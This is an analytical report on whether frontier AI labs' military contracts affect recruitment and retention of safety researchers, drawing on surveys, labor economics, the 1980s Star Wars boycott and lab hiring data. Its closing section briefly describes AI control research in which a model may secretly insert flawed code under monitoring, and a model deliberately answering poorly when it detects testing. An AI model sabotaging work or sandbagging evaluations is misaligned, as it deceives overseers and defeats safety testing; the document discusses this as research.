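The military uses each survey asked about probably matter even more. The most warlike project in CSET's survey was a headset, while Zhang and colleagues asked about lethal autonomous weapons. That difference alone could explain why CSET's survey seems to show an industry open to military work while Zhang's seems to show a field opposed to it.

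According to ExecutiveGov (2022), RAND found more similarities than differences between engineers at defense contractors, Silicon Valley staff and university alumni. The choice of respondents may therefore matter less than one would expect, although including the contractors' engineers might have made the results look more favorable to the Pentagon, since they had already accepted military work.

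### Who did not answer

CSET's survey had a 4% response rate. People with strong views on the military, for or against, may have been more likely to reply, though some who despise the Pentagon may have ignored the invitation. CSET partly tested for this by removing the words "defense" and "security" from some invitations, which barely changed the response rate. Respondents also resembled the people invited in location and employer size, which is mildly reassuring, but people at the same company can hold very different opinions about war.

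In the recruitment plan for RAND's study, which has the same title as the report, Ryseff hoped for 5,000 completed surveys, including 500 each from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. RAND received less than a quarter of that total. The Pentagon paid for the study, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. Engineers who distrusted the Pentagon and knew it was the sponsor had an extra reason not to take part, so the published figures may understate engineers' discomfort.

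The age of the surveys is a more serious problem. Each contract CSET described had a single purpose, and respondents cared a great deal about what it was. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements cover general-purpose models and often don't specify how they will be used. Nobody knows whether staff see such an agreement as respondents saw contracts for storm prediction, headsets or autonomous weapons.

Politics has changed too. In 2020, only two of the written answers to CSET's survey gave the administration then in office as a reason to refuse. In 2026, anger at federal officers prompted Alex Turner's campaign at Google. Someone willing to work for the Pentagon under one administration may refuse under another, and a survey from 2020 cannot measure that change.

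Safety researchers' answers would barely affect the overall results of these surveys even if many had responded. If they had made up 2 percent of RAND's respondents, or about 24 people, and all of them had changed their answers about unsupervised lethal force, the result would have moved by only two percentage points.

AI safety researchers could be more or less opposed to military work than the average AI researcher. They know better than most how unreliable models can be, which is a reason to keep models out of weapons. But some also think that the military will use AI whatever they do, and that it should have people involved who understand how models fail. A strong majority of the machine-learning researchers in Zhang's survey wanted the field to prioritize AI safety research, but that doesn't make them safety researchers. The overall percentages also don't show whether the respondents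 who cared most about safety were the most opposed to military work.

Of the 3,718 researchers who named their greatest worry in the University College London survey, 3.4 percent wrote about existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction, and 4 percent about alignment and control. These researchers, at most about 275 people, are the closest to a safety-minded group in any of these surveys. The survey also asked about military funding, so the data could show how this group views it, but O’Donovan and colleagues do not report the group's answers.

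## How do moral objections affect who takes a job, and at what pay?

Someone who says in a survey that she dislikes military work may still join a lab that does it if the lab pays enough or has the best research. Economists treat her objection as a drawback of the job, like a long commute, that higher pay can offset. In experiments, such objections raise pay and change who takes the work, though most participants were students or online freelancers. In the best historical test, thousands of American scientists boycotted missile-defense research in 1985–86 without visibly leaving the program short of researchers.

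### The price of an objection

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, put the economic account into one line. A worker accepts a job when

w − c − θm ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, m is how immoral the work seems, θ (theta) is how much this person minds doing immoral work, and u is the value of the best alternative. The product θm is the extra pay that would just make up for the person's objection. An employer whose work many people find objectionable has to pay some of them this extra amount, hire people who mind less, or both. The extra pay depends on the last person the employer needs to hire, not on the average candidate.

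An invented example shows why this matters for safety teams. Suppose 100 engineers are qualified for a lab's 60 engineering posts, and 25 of them object to its Pentagon contract. The lab can fill every post from the other 75 without paying anyone extra. It could do the same even if 40 objected, since 60 would remain.

Now suppose the lab also needs ten specialists in catching models that deceive their testers, and only ten suitable people exist. Five of them object. Four would come for an extra $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000 a year, and the fifth would not come at any salary. If the lab bargains with each person separately, it can hire nine of the ten for an extra $750,000 a year. If everyone on the team must earn the same, it must pay all nine the extra $400,000, which adds $3.6 million a year. If the lab refuses to pay any premium, it will fill only half of its specialist posts,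 but a company-wide report will look healthy because 65 of its 70 posts, or 93 percent, will be filled.

Money isn't the only remedy. A lab can also lower m by changing the contract, which reduces every objector's price at once.

The equation works less well for defense work because it gives each job a single m, as if everyone agreed how bad the work was and differed only in how much they cared. That assumption fits selling tobacco better than arming a democracy, which many people think is good. For them θm is in effect negative, and they would take the military job for less pay than a civilian one. A Pentagon contract could therefore make some people more expensive to hire and others cheaper.

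If the alternative, u, is a university job, an objector who leaves a lab may find that the Pentagon is a customer there too. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024).

### Pay in industries with a bad name

Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned "exorbitant rewards", partly because the public thought the work disreputable. To see whether something similar happens today, Schneider and colleagues asked 177 Swiss students to rate 20 industries from very moral to very immoral. They compared the ratings with the hourly wages of about 32,600 workers in a national labor survey from 2010 to 2016. Weapons manufacturing, tobacco and lending were among the industries they had expected people to condemn.

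After adjusting for age, experience, managerial duties, industry size and other factors, the researchers found that wages were 14.8 percent higher for each standard deviation (a typical difference between industries) in perceived immorality. They had chosen the industries themselves, which could have biased the result, so they had assistants who didn't know the research question choose another 50. The premium fell to 7.4 percent when students rated the industries and 9.1 percent when 303 members of the public did.

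These figures are correlations. Lending is one of the industries with a bad reputation, and banks may pay well for reasons unrelated to morality. The comparison also covers whole industries, whereas a frontier lab that takes a military contract remains mostly a civilian business. At the salaries labs pay their top researchers, a premium of around 10% would be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary negotiation.

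### A job that someone else will do anyway

Schneider and colleagues built small labor markets in which the jobs differed only in their morality. First, 240 people in Zurich, mostly students, played a dice game in which they could lie for money at the expense of another person and a UNICEF malaria fund. About 27 percent lied for gain. The players then bid for work in groups of six, over 15 rounds. In some groups the job was to give a stranger harmless advice, and in others it was to recommend, in writing, the one option out of ten that would cost the stranger money and deprive the fund of one child's treatment.

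Almost all participants bid for the harmless job. For the harmful job, participants who lied bid 91 percent of the time and the others 62 percent. Those who did not bid were refusing the harmful job at any wage up to 50 francs a round, when the harmless job paid about three. The harmful job paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the gap did not shrink as participants saw others earn more.

In that market, refusing a job could prevent some harm, because jobs that nobody took went undone. A second experiment, with 354 people, removed this reason for refusing by having computer workers fill any of the four jobs that no human wanted. The job was to choose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans, and to move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which most participants disliked. Anyone hired could give up 0.20 francs to move less money.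 The computer workers never did this, so a person who cared only about results should have wanted the job.

The more honest players still bid less often than the liars (79 percent of the time versus 97 percent) and asked for more pay when they did. The liars got the work about 21 percentage points more often. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid roughly 1.6 times as much as an equivalent job that moved money in the opposite direction. One participant gave up the session's earnings rather than take part, knowing that this would not change the donations.

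People at labs often hear that if they refuse military work, someone less careful will do it. That was true in this experiment, and it may have weakened players' reluctance but did not remove it. Most of the honest players did bid.

Schneider and colleagues found that workers in the harmful job made the small sacrifice to limit the damage about 34 percent of the time, while workers in the good job made the same sacrifice to increase the benefit only 17 percent of the time. They had expected workers in the harmful job to behave worse. Higher pay in that job may explain part of the difference, since people with more money can better afford the sacrifice. Across both jobs, honest players made the sacrifice in 40 percent of cases and liars in 16 percent. If that carries over to a lab, the people it loses to moral objections are the ones most willing to make a sacrifice to limit harm.

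This finding may not apply to AI safety researchers considering defense work. Participants had only a few francs at stake, and none risked losing a career, a visa or stock options. Most also thought the task was immoral, and the people who took it most readily had just lied for money. We can't infer from their behavior how to recruit or retain an engineer who accepts a Pentagon contract because she believes it will deter a war.

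### Employers with a good cause

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, studied the opposite case, an employer that does good. She recruited people for short jobs in two online marketplaces and told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility. In one experiment, the message lowered the average pay people asked for only marginally, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. In the other, people who read the message bid 44 percent less for the same job.

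The marketplaces were Elance, where designers and programmers sold their services, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people label images for very little pay. The result for the best performers is more relevant to a lab, because safety teams depend on a few people with many offers. Still, a freelancer who accepts less money for a short task isn't giving up much.

The lower bids may also have little to do with altruism. According to Columbia Business School, where Burbano works, workers trust responsible firms more and expect better treatment from them. If so, a company that drops a public commitment, as Google did with its weapons pledge, might worry even staff who don't mind weapons work, because they may wonder whether it will drop other promises.

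Social commitments affect applications as well as pay. Schneider and colleagues cite a field experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List in which a firm drew substantially more applicants when it advertised its work as socially oriented. Social commitments can improve a firm's output both by attracting different people and by making existing staff work harder. Conversely, labs can lose work from staff who object but have not yet left. Google began to lose Alex Turner's work before he resigned, and a count of departures would not include that loss.

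The evidence closest to a research lab comes from the economist Scott Stern, who compared the job offers each young biologist had received. Employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research tended to offer lower pay. Classified work restricts that freedom, so a safety researcher who can't publish what she learns from a secret deployment may want more money even if she has no objection to the military.

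### The Star Wars boycott

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars". Its science office began recruiting academics in the spring of 1985, and the office's director, James Ionson, said their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and help with Congress, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. MIT's president protested that his university would "not be so used".

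Cornell graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund and postdoctoral researcher David Wright began circulating a petition whose signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to that July's Physics Today. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar one at the University of Illinois, and the two drives merged. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By October, the signers included nearly 60 percent of the combined faculty of 20 top-ranked physics departments, the organizers told The Christian Science Monitor (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*).

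The share was higher in some departments. At Princeton, 75 percent of the physics faculty and 60 percent of the mathematicians signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. At Illinois, 53 of 73 physicists signed. Engineers seem to have been more open to the money. The director of Cornell's electrical engineering department estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of its faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, Physics Today reported in November 1985.

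Most of these people were not refusing all military work. A polling firm hired by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, interviewed 549 randomly chosen physicists. They called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 percent to 29, but more of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the stealth bomber. They also favored basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 percent to 21. The Harvard physicist Sheldon Glashow thought the promise of a foolproof shield insulted his colleagues' scientific judgment more than their moral sensibilities. AI researchers who say today's models are too unreliable to control weapons are making a similar objection.

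Signers of the pledge also gave up less than a lab employee who resigns. A professor who refused SDI money kept her salary and could apply to other sponsors. Losing a military sponsor can still hurt researchers, particularly early in their careers. According to *Retreating from Science*, after Pentagon funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds in the 1970s, young scientists who had depended on it were more likely than their peers to leave academia, many of them for industry.

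### Who did the research instead

Even a complete academic boycott could have stopped only a small part of the program, because most of the contract money went to companies. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986) sorted $959 million of fiscal 1985 contract money by recipient and found that companies received 83 percent and universities 1.9 percent. The government had probably committed most of that money before the pledge spread, so the boycott did not cause the universities' small share.

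Funding for Ionson's office grew anyway, from $28 million in fiscal 1985 to $111 million in 1986, though this included programs for small businesses and medical lasers. His office had received about three thousand inquiries from scientists. J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, took SDI money to pay for his research on growing semiconductor crystals, according to Charles in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*. In the equation, the "basic research" label that Widder and colleagues criticize lowers m without changing the sponsor.

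Simon Worden, an assistant to SDI's director, said that only a small percentage of people in technical and engineering fields had signed the boycott pledge and that very little of the program was basic research. In October 1987 a spokesman claimed that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". Program officials had an interest in saying so, but the contract figures do support them on the number of people willing to take the money. The figures don't show whether those people were as good as the ones who refused, because an office can spend its whole budget even if its first choices turn it down.

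The signers wanted to deny SDI legitimacy as well as labor, and a boycott can embarrass the customer even if it doesn't create a shortage. In their pledge, as reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), they warned that participation would lend a university's name to the program and "give legitimacy" to it. Kogut hoped to slow SDI's growth long enough for Congress to reconsider.

SDI was like the lab filling its 60 engineering posts in the invented example, because it drew on a large pool in which enough people didn't object. The closest thing to losing one of the ten specialists was Peter Hagelstein's resignation from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Scientist's *So They Say* describes him as the architect of the X-ray laser that inspired SDI. It is unclear how far his departure set the program back.

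### Doubters inside the program

Sorting is the process by which people with different values end up with different employers. At Livermore, sorting did not keep out everyone who doubted SDI, which would have left only believers to judge whether it worked. Most scientists there enthusiastically supported SDI research but questioned how officials were managing the program, according to a press report held by the Reagan Library (2025). SDI was meant to make warheads useless, but Robert Perret, who headed the laboratory's systems analysis section, said that a country facing a new missile defense would have to build more powerful ones to get through it.

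Other doubters at government and industrial laboratories wrote to Congress in June 1986. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986) expressed "serious concerns" about SDI, and its sponsors asked Congress to limit the program to exploratory research. They did not ask anyone to refuse SDI money. Physics Today explained that laboratory staff had little control over who paid for their work, so for some of them a pledge to refuse it might have amounted to a promise to resign. Researchers who work on Gemini are in a similar position. The letter had more than 2,000 signatures by October, but many signers no longer worked at such laboratories or had never worked on SDI, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how common doubt was within the program.

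Some doubters did leave. Richard Ruquist was enthusiastic about missile defense years before SDI existed and had no moral objection to it when he started. Scores of his own technical analyses convinced him that it was a terrible mistake, and in February 1987 he resigned from a major SDI contractor, as he recounts in an essay (Ruquist (1988), in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars*). The contractor lost someone who knew the program's weaknesses in detail.

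Scientists' objections could also affect whether the Pentagon funded them. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told senators in 1985 that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who were outspoken in rejecting the department's aims, even for basic research. Scientists who wanted to keep their grants therefore had a reason to keep quiet about any objections to the missile shield.

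The boycott of SDI could have mattered a good deal, because in a poll of 549 physicists, opposition to the program was strongest among those who said they knew the most about it. But the physicists rated their own knowledge, and people with strong opinions tend to think they are well informed. No comparable poll covered the program's staff, so there is no way to tell whether doubters became rarer among them as the boycott spread.

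## Do hiring and retention figures show an effect of defense work?

Hiring and retention figures show DeepMind losing ground and Anthropic gaining it, but they don't show that defense work was the cause. Anthropic was already ahead before the disputes of 2026, while it was itself supplying the military. None of the published figures separates safety researchers from other technical staff.

### DeepMind's falling ratio

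The fullest data come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical people work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, compiled from public information in August 2026. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers and similar staff, but not managers, executives, interns or people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs. The data would include safety researchers like Alex Turner but would not identify them as safety researchers.

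Zeki calculated the ratio of hires to departures at each lab. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12:1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2:1 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki compiled the data at least a month before that last quarter ended.

That sounds like an exodus, but the ratio depends on hiring as much as on departures. If a lab's headcount grows by a share g in a year, and a share d of its staff leave, the ratio is

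r = (g + d) / d = 1 + g/d

because the lab must replace everyone who left before it can grow. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people hires 1,440 in a year and loses 120. Its ratio is 12. If it hires only 240 the next year and again loses 120, the ratio drops to 2, although departures have not risen at all.

DeepMind's starting ratio of 12 to 1 also looks unusually high. According to Zeki, DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown 27 percent a year since 2022. At that pace, the ratio would mean that only about 2.5 percent of staff left each year. The rate for engineers at large technology companies is about 9 percent, according to SignalFire (2026), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks careers. DeepMind was probably adding people much faster than usual in that quarter. Google merged it with Google Brain in April 2023 and moved more model-building teams into it a year later (PYMNTS,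 *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*). If Zeki counted the people from Brain as arrivals, the ratio would have fallen afterwards whatever Google did about weapons.

The most recent departures may be missing from the data. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites reports that some DeepMind researchers had noncompete clauses that kept them on salary but barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months. A researcher under such a clause who resigned in May 2026 over the Pentagon agreement could not have joined a rival lab before November.

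DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, the sharpest regional drop Zeki recorded for a major lab. A lab's share can fall even if it hires as many people as before, if others hire more. Since 2022, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97 percent a year and Anthropic's by 152 percent, both from a much smaller base. Zeki found that Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained most from DeepMind's decline in the region.

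### Where DeepMind's leavers went

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both had Pentagon contracts for some or all of that year, so at least 39 percent of leavers were not avoiding military suppliers.

People who object to all military work are more likely to be among the remaining 40 percent. Some of that 40 percent founded startups, and others may have gone to universities or, like Turner, left without a new job. A breakdown of this group would be better evidence of moral objections than moves between the big labs are.

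Anthropic's popularity among researchers leaving other labs fits the idea that researchers prefer a lab with red lines, but that popularity began well before the Pentagon asked the company to drop them.

### Anthropic's lead before the dispute

As an earlier baseline, SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate each lab's two-year retention rate, the share of new hires still there two years later. The rate was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

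Anthropic's 80 percent two-year retention rate covers employees who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). Their two-year periods had ended by early 2025, about when Google dropped its weapons pledge and months before the four labs signed their Pentagon contracts. These retention rates therefore cannot reflect any of the later decisions.

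Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind means little. The company had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, according to Fortune, so if SignalFire followed 150 of them, two percentage points would be three people. Lab size may also partly explain the flows between labs. If a lab of 2,000 people and a lab of 250 each lost 2 percent of their staff to the other, 40 people would move to the smaller lab and five to the larger, a ratio of 8 to 1, even though staff at both were equally willing to switch. SignalFire acknowledged that a popular startup would be expected to draw people from a larger, older company, but still found the scale of the shift striking.

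In Zeki's figures for 2025, Anthropic was much further ahead, with 22 arrivals for each departure, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Anthropic supplied Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies throughout that year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported early the next year that Anthropic had until recently been the only one of its peers approved for classified military systems. So the lab with the most sensitive military work was also the most successful at hiring and keeping technical staff. It might have done better still without that work, but any loss was small compared with whatever was attracting people.

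SignalFire's own ratios from the summer of 2025 rank the companies in the same order, but with much smaller gaps. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives 2.68 engineers hired for each one lost at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google as a whole. By the formula above, if Anthropic grew by 152 percent in 2025, a ratio of 22 to 1 would mean that it lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, which is believable. A ratio of 2.68 would mean that it lost about 90, which is very hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own 80 percent retention rate. The two firms count different jobs and perhaps different months, so the order of the labs is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

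At least one well-known safety researcher, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the military. He left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

### Amodei's account of the Meta offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to staff a new "superintelligence" lab by offering researchers at other companies signing bonuses reported at up to $100 million. Amodei said on a podcast that "a lot fewer people from Anthropic have been caught by these" than from other companies (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He thought this was because his staff believed in the company's mission, and said that Anthropic would not raise anyone's pay to match an offer.

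Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was describing his own company and gave no numbers. The known cases are consistent with his account. Burleigh (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* that at least seven people had left OpenAI for Meta, while Jackson names two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic. But OpenAI was a larger company with more people to lose. Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay, since their stock was rising fast. Burleigh put the company's value at $61.5 billion, and OODA Loop put it at $170 billion at about the same time.

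Amodei spoke the same month Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract. If he is right that belief in the mission kept people there, defense work had not yet destroyed that belief.

### Other explanations for DeepMind's losses

Nolan interviewed three current and two former DeepMind employees about the departures. They blamed rivals' cash offers, stock in companies not yet public, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and falling morale. Some current and former staff also said the lab had changed. One former engineer told her that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

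Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, offers publishing as an explanation. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Researchers said this made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. That would especially matter to safety researchers, because finding such weaknesses is a large part of their job. A safety researcher could leave because of these rules, regardless of defense work.

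Pay had been rising for years, but Meta's offers pushed it much higher. Nolan reports that Google responded by giving some staff large retention and equity bonuses. OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees take ownership of their stock sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

The stock of a company about to go public can be worth more than any bonus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic confidentially filed a draft for its share offering in June 2026 and that investors expect OpenAI's offering next year. One DeepMind employee described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs", meaning labs that had not yet sold shares to the public. Anthropic seems to have worried about attracting people who come for the stock. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it asks candidates how they would feel if its stock became worthless.

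Most of these pressures began within a few months of one of Google's defense decisions:

| Explanation | When it began or grew | Nearest defense decision at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from research to products | From the 2023 merger with Google Brain | Weapons pledge removed, February 2025 |
| Tighter publishing rules | Reported in April 2025 | Weapons pledge removed, February 2025 |
| Meta's very large offers | June 2025 | Pentagon contract, July 2025 |
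| Stock in labs about to go public | Anthropic's draft filing, June 2026 | Classified agreement, April 2026 |
| Frustration at falling behind | Missed model releases, June and July 2026 | Classified agreement, April 2026 |

Only the shift toward products clearly began long before Google changed its position on weapons. Quarterly figures would show whether most of the fall in DeepMind's ratio came in 2023 and 2024, in which case the defense decisions cannot explain it. For later departures, the dates are too close together to separate the possible causes. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026, less than two months after the Pentagon agreement and in the same month as Anthropic's filing. He is not known to have objected to the agreement, but the date of his move fits either explanation.

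Some departures may have had two necessary causes. In the economists' equation for who accepts a job, a valuable offer from another lab raises the value of the best alternative. A researcher who had tolerated Google's military work for a year might then decide that staying was no longer worth it. She would have stayed if either the offer or the military contract had been absent, so her departure could not be attributed to money or principle alone.

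### What Google says about departures

*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, July 2026) quotes anonymous sources as saying that the Pentagon deal comes up often in exit interviews. The article also reports that Google denied employees were leaving in large numbers over the deal. Google said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90 percent of people offered an AI job accepted.

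These claims don't necessarily conflict. Departing staff may often mention the deal even if fewer people are leaving, and the deal may not be their main reason for leaving. Some people who spoke to Axios tied low morale to the military work, while others blamed burnout on being a step behind competitors.

Google's attrition figure is weak evidence about the agreement's effect on retention because the half-year it covers ended only about two months after the company signed, and Kirsch and Liguori did not resign until October. The figure also covers AI staff across the company, so a safety team could lose a quarter of its members without noticeably changing it.

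The acceptance rate is even less informative, because candidates who object to a company usually drop out long before it makes an offer, or never apply. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written with an Anthropic recruiter, reports that 88 percent of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted. Google's rate in 2026 was therefore at least as high as Anthropic's in 2025, although people preferred Anthropic by every other measure.

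### How many resignations would show up

Even complete records might not reveal an effect, because safety teams are small. Take an invented team of 100 safety researchers that normally loses 15 people a year. That rate is realistic, since SignalFire's two-year figures work out to annual losses of about 12 percent at DeepMind and 18 percent at OpenAI. If people decide to leave independently of one another, the number of exits in a year roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k exits is

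P(k) = e^(−15) × 15^k / k!

In about three-quarters of years, this team would lose between 11 and 19 people. It would lose 23 or more by chance in about 3 percent of years. Researchers commonly treat a result as unlikely to be chance if its probability is under 5 percent, and 23 is the smallest number of exits that meets that standard.

Suppose that five people resign over a military contract, on top of the usual 15 or so. The total would reach the detection threshold of 23 only about 28 percent of the time, so a contract that raised departures by a third would go undetected in most years. The contract would have to cause about 12 resignations to have an 80 percent chance of being detected, so a single resignation like Turner's would not be detectable in these figures.

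Exits from real teams are even harder to interpret, because people often leave together. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic, and Hurd says that researchers who start companies tend to bring friends. When people leave in groups, years with unusually many exits happen more often by chance, so even 23 exits would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

The normal rate can also change. If Meta's offers had raised it from 15 to 20 departures a year, the team would lose 23 or more people in about 28 percent of years even if no one left over defense work.

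Combining figures from several labs would make an effect easier to detect. Five such teams would normally lose 75 people a year together, and 92 exits would be about as unlikely as 23 from one team. If each team lost five extra people, the combined count would have about an 80 percent chance of reaching 92. This works only if all five labs report their numbers, including any that lost nobody over a contract.

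### A better test

The labs already hold most of the data needed to determine whether defense work affects hiring and retention. Google, for example, must have tracked departures and job offers to give Axios its two figures. No lab appears to have published such figures for its safety staff in 2026. Three kinds would be especially useful.

- **Exits by team and reason.** The lab should record whether someone objected to all military work, to particular uses or to the terms of a contract, because each calls for a different response. It should also ask when the person began to think about leaving, and use the date of resignation, since a noncompete clause can delay the next job by a year. Departing employees may not be frank with an employer whose reference they need, so an outside body should ask them again some months later.
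- **Declined offers.** These should include candidates who withdrew during interviews or turned down a recruiter's first approach. The lab should also note how highly it had ranked them, because a team can fill every post and still lose its first choices.
- **Applications before and after each agreement.** These are the most sensitive measure because there are so many of them. If a safety team normally gets 1,000 applications a quarter, chance alone would seldom move the number by more than about 60, so a fall of 10 percent would stand out.

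Researchers could then compare safety teams with other technical teams at the same lab. Rivals' offers, a slow model release or an upcoming share sale should affect both, while a contract that particularly troubles safety researchers should affect their team more. The labs also reached their agreements at different times, OpenAI in February 2026 and Google in April. If applications to safety teams fell at each lab soon after its own agreement, an industry-wide trend would be an unlikely explanation.

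Anthropic would be a poor comparison for Google because each person who switched would change the gap between their application counts by two. If 50 people applied to Anthropic instead of Google after the April agreement, the gap would change by 100. Comparisons with universities and nonprofit research groups that hire safety researchers would have the same problem if objectors went there. The best check would be to follow individuals, such as everyone who finished a doctorate in a safety-related field that year.

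Outsiders could start tracking safety researchers' moves without the labs' help. Zeki already sorts people by expertise. It found that specialists in large language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind over the past year but only 15.6 percent of those who joined. These percentages alone don't establish the net loss that Nolan describes. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Outsiders could use the same method to count specialists in alignment and interpretability, preferably reporting numbers of people as well as percentages.

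Anthropic's retention figures for the coming years will be hard to interpret. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, about half the staff joined after the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and their two-year retention rate won't be known before 2028. By then many of them may have left because they can afford to. Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, on the day Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, that many employees were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires.

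## Does defense work attract security-minded staff, and do they make a lab safer?

Hiring totals can't show whether a lab that loses an alignment researcher and gains a former intelligence officer has become safer. Since 2024, frontier labs have brought in several well-known people from military and intelligence work, and some have skills that make a model harder to steal or misuse. But defense contracts explain only some of these appointments. Few of the newcomers have experience detecting when a model pursues its own aims, the risk many safety researchers worry about most.

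### The case for security-minded staff

The best argument for these hires is that they could help a lab protect its model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's filters and retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse, which undoes much of the lab's safety work. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to attack a lab's weights. They thought that no lab could yet protect its weights from the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

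AI also makes attacks easier. OpenAI president Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that models can increasingly automate parts of real cyberattacks and find weaknesses that people have overlooked, such as forgotten permissions. He wants organizations to improve their defenses much faster than they are used to.

People from security work also tend to assume that someone is trying to deceive them, and this habit could help with misaligned models. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a strong model might be trying to sabotage its users and looked for ways to get useful work from it anyway, much as an intelligence officer would with an informant of doubtful loyalty. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote code, sometimes with a deliberately hidden flaw, while a weaker, trusted model picked out suspicious code for a limited number of human checks.

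Defense contracts could attract security-minded staff through the clearance system. Applicants for a US security clearance need a government agency or a cleared company to sponsor them. People who leave cleared work generally have about two years to return before they need a new investigation. A lab with classified contracts can therefore offer departing officials a way to keep their clearances active, which a lab without such contracts can't.

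This helps a lab recruit, but only among people who value their clearances, and much of the expertise is available without hiring them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris developed their methods at Redwood Research, a small AI safety nonprofit, and a lab that wants to guard against possible sabotage by its models can read their paper.

### What each kind of specialist can do

Information-security specialists limit who can copy a model's weights, watch for unusual data transfers, and look for employees who are secretly working for someone else. They also build the closed environments in which labs test dangerous models. Their work reduces the harm that thieves and spies can do, and it can limit what a misaligned model can access, but it doesn't correct the misalignment.

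Experts on biological, nuclear and cyber threats test whether a model could help someone cause a disaster. In a trial published in January 2024, OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, tasks related to making a biological threat. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, and others only the internet. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, provided the biosecurity expertise. Only someone who knows laboratory work can judge whether a model's confident answer would work in practice.

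Such a test measures what people could do with the model's help. It can miss a model that deliberately answers poorly because it detects that it is being tested. A virologist who saw a wrong answer would reasonably conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. To check whether the model was withholding it, the lab needs alignment or interpretability researchers, who might retrain the model to draw out its best performance or look for the knowledge inside it.

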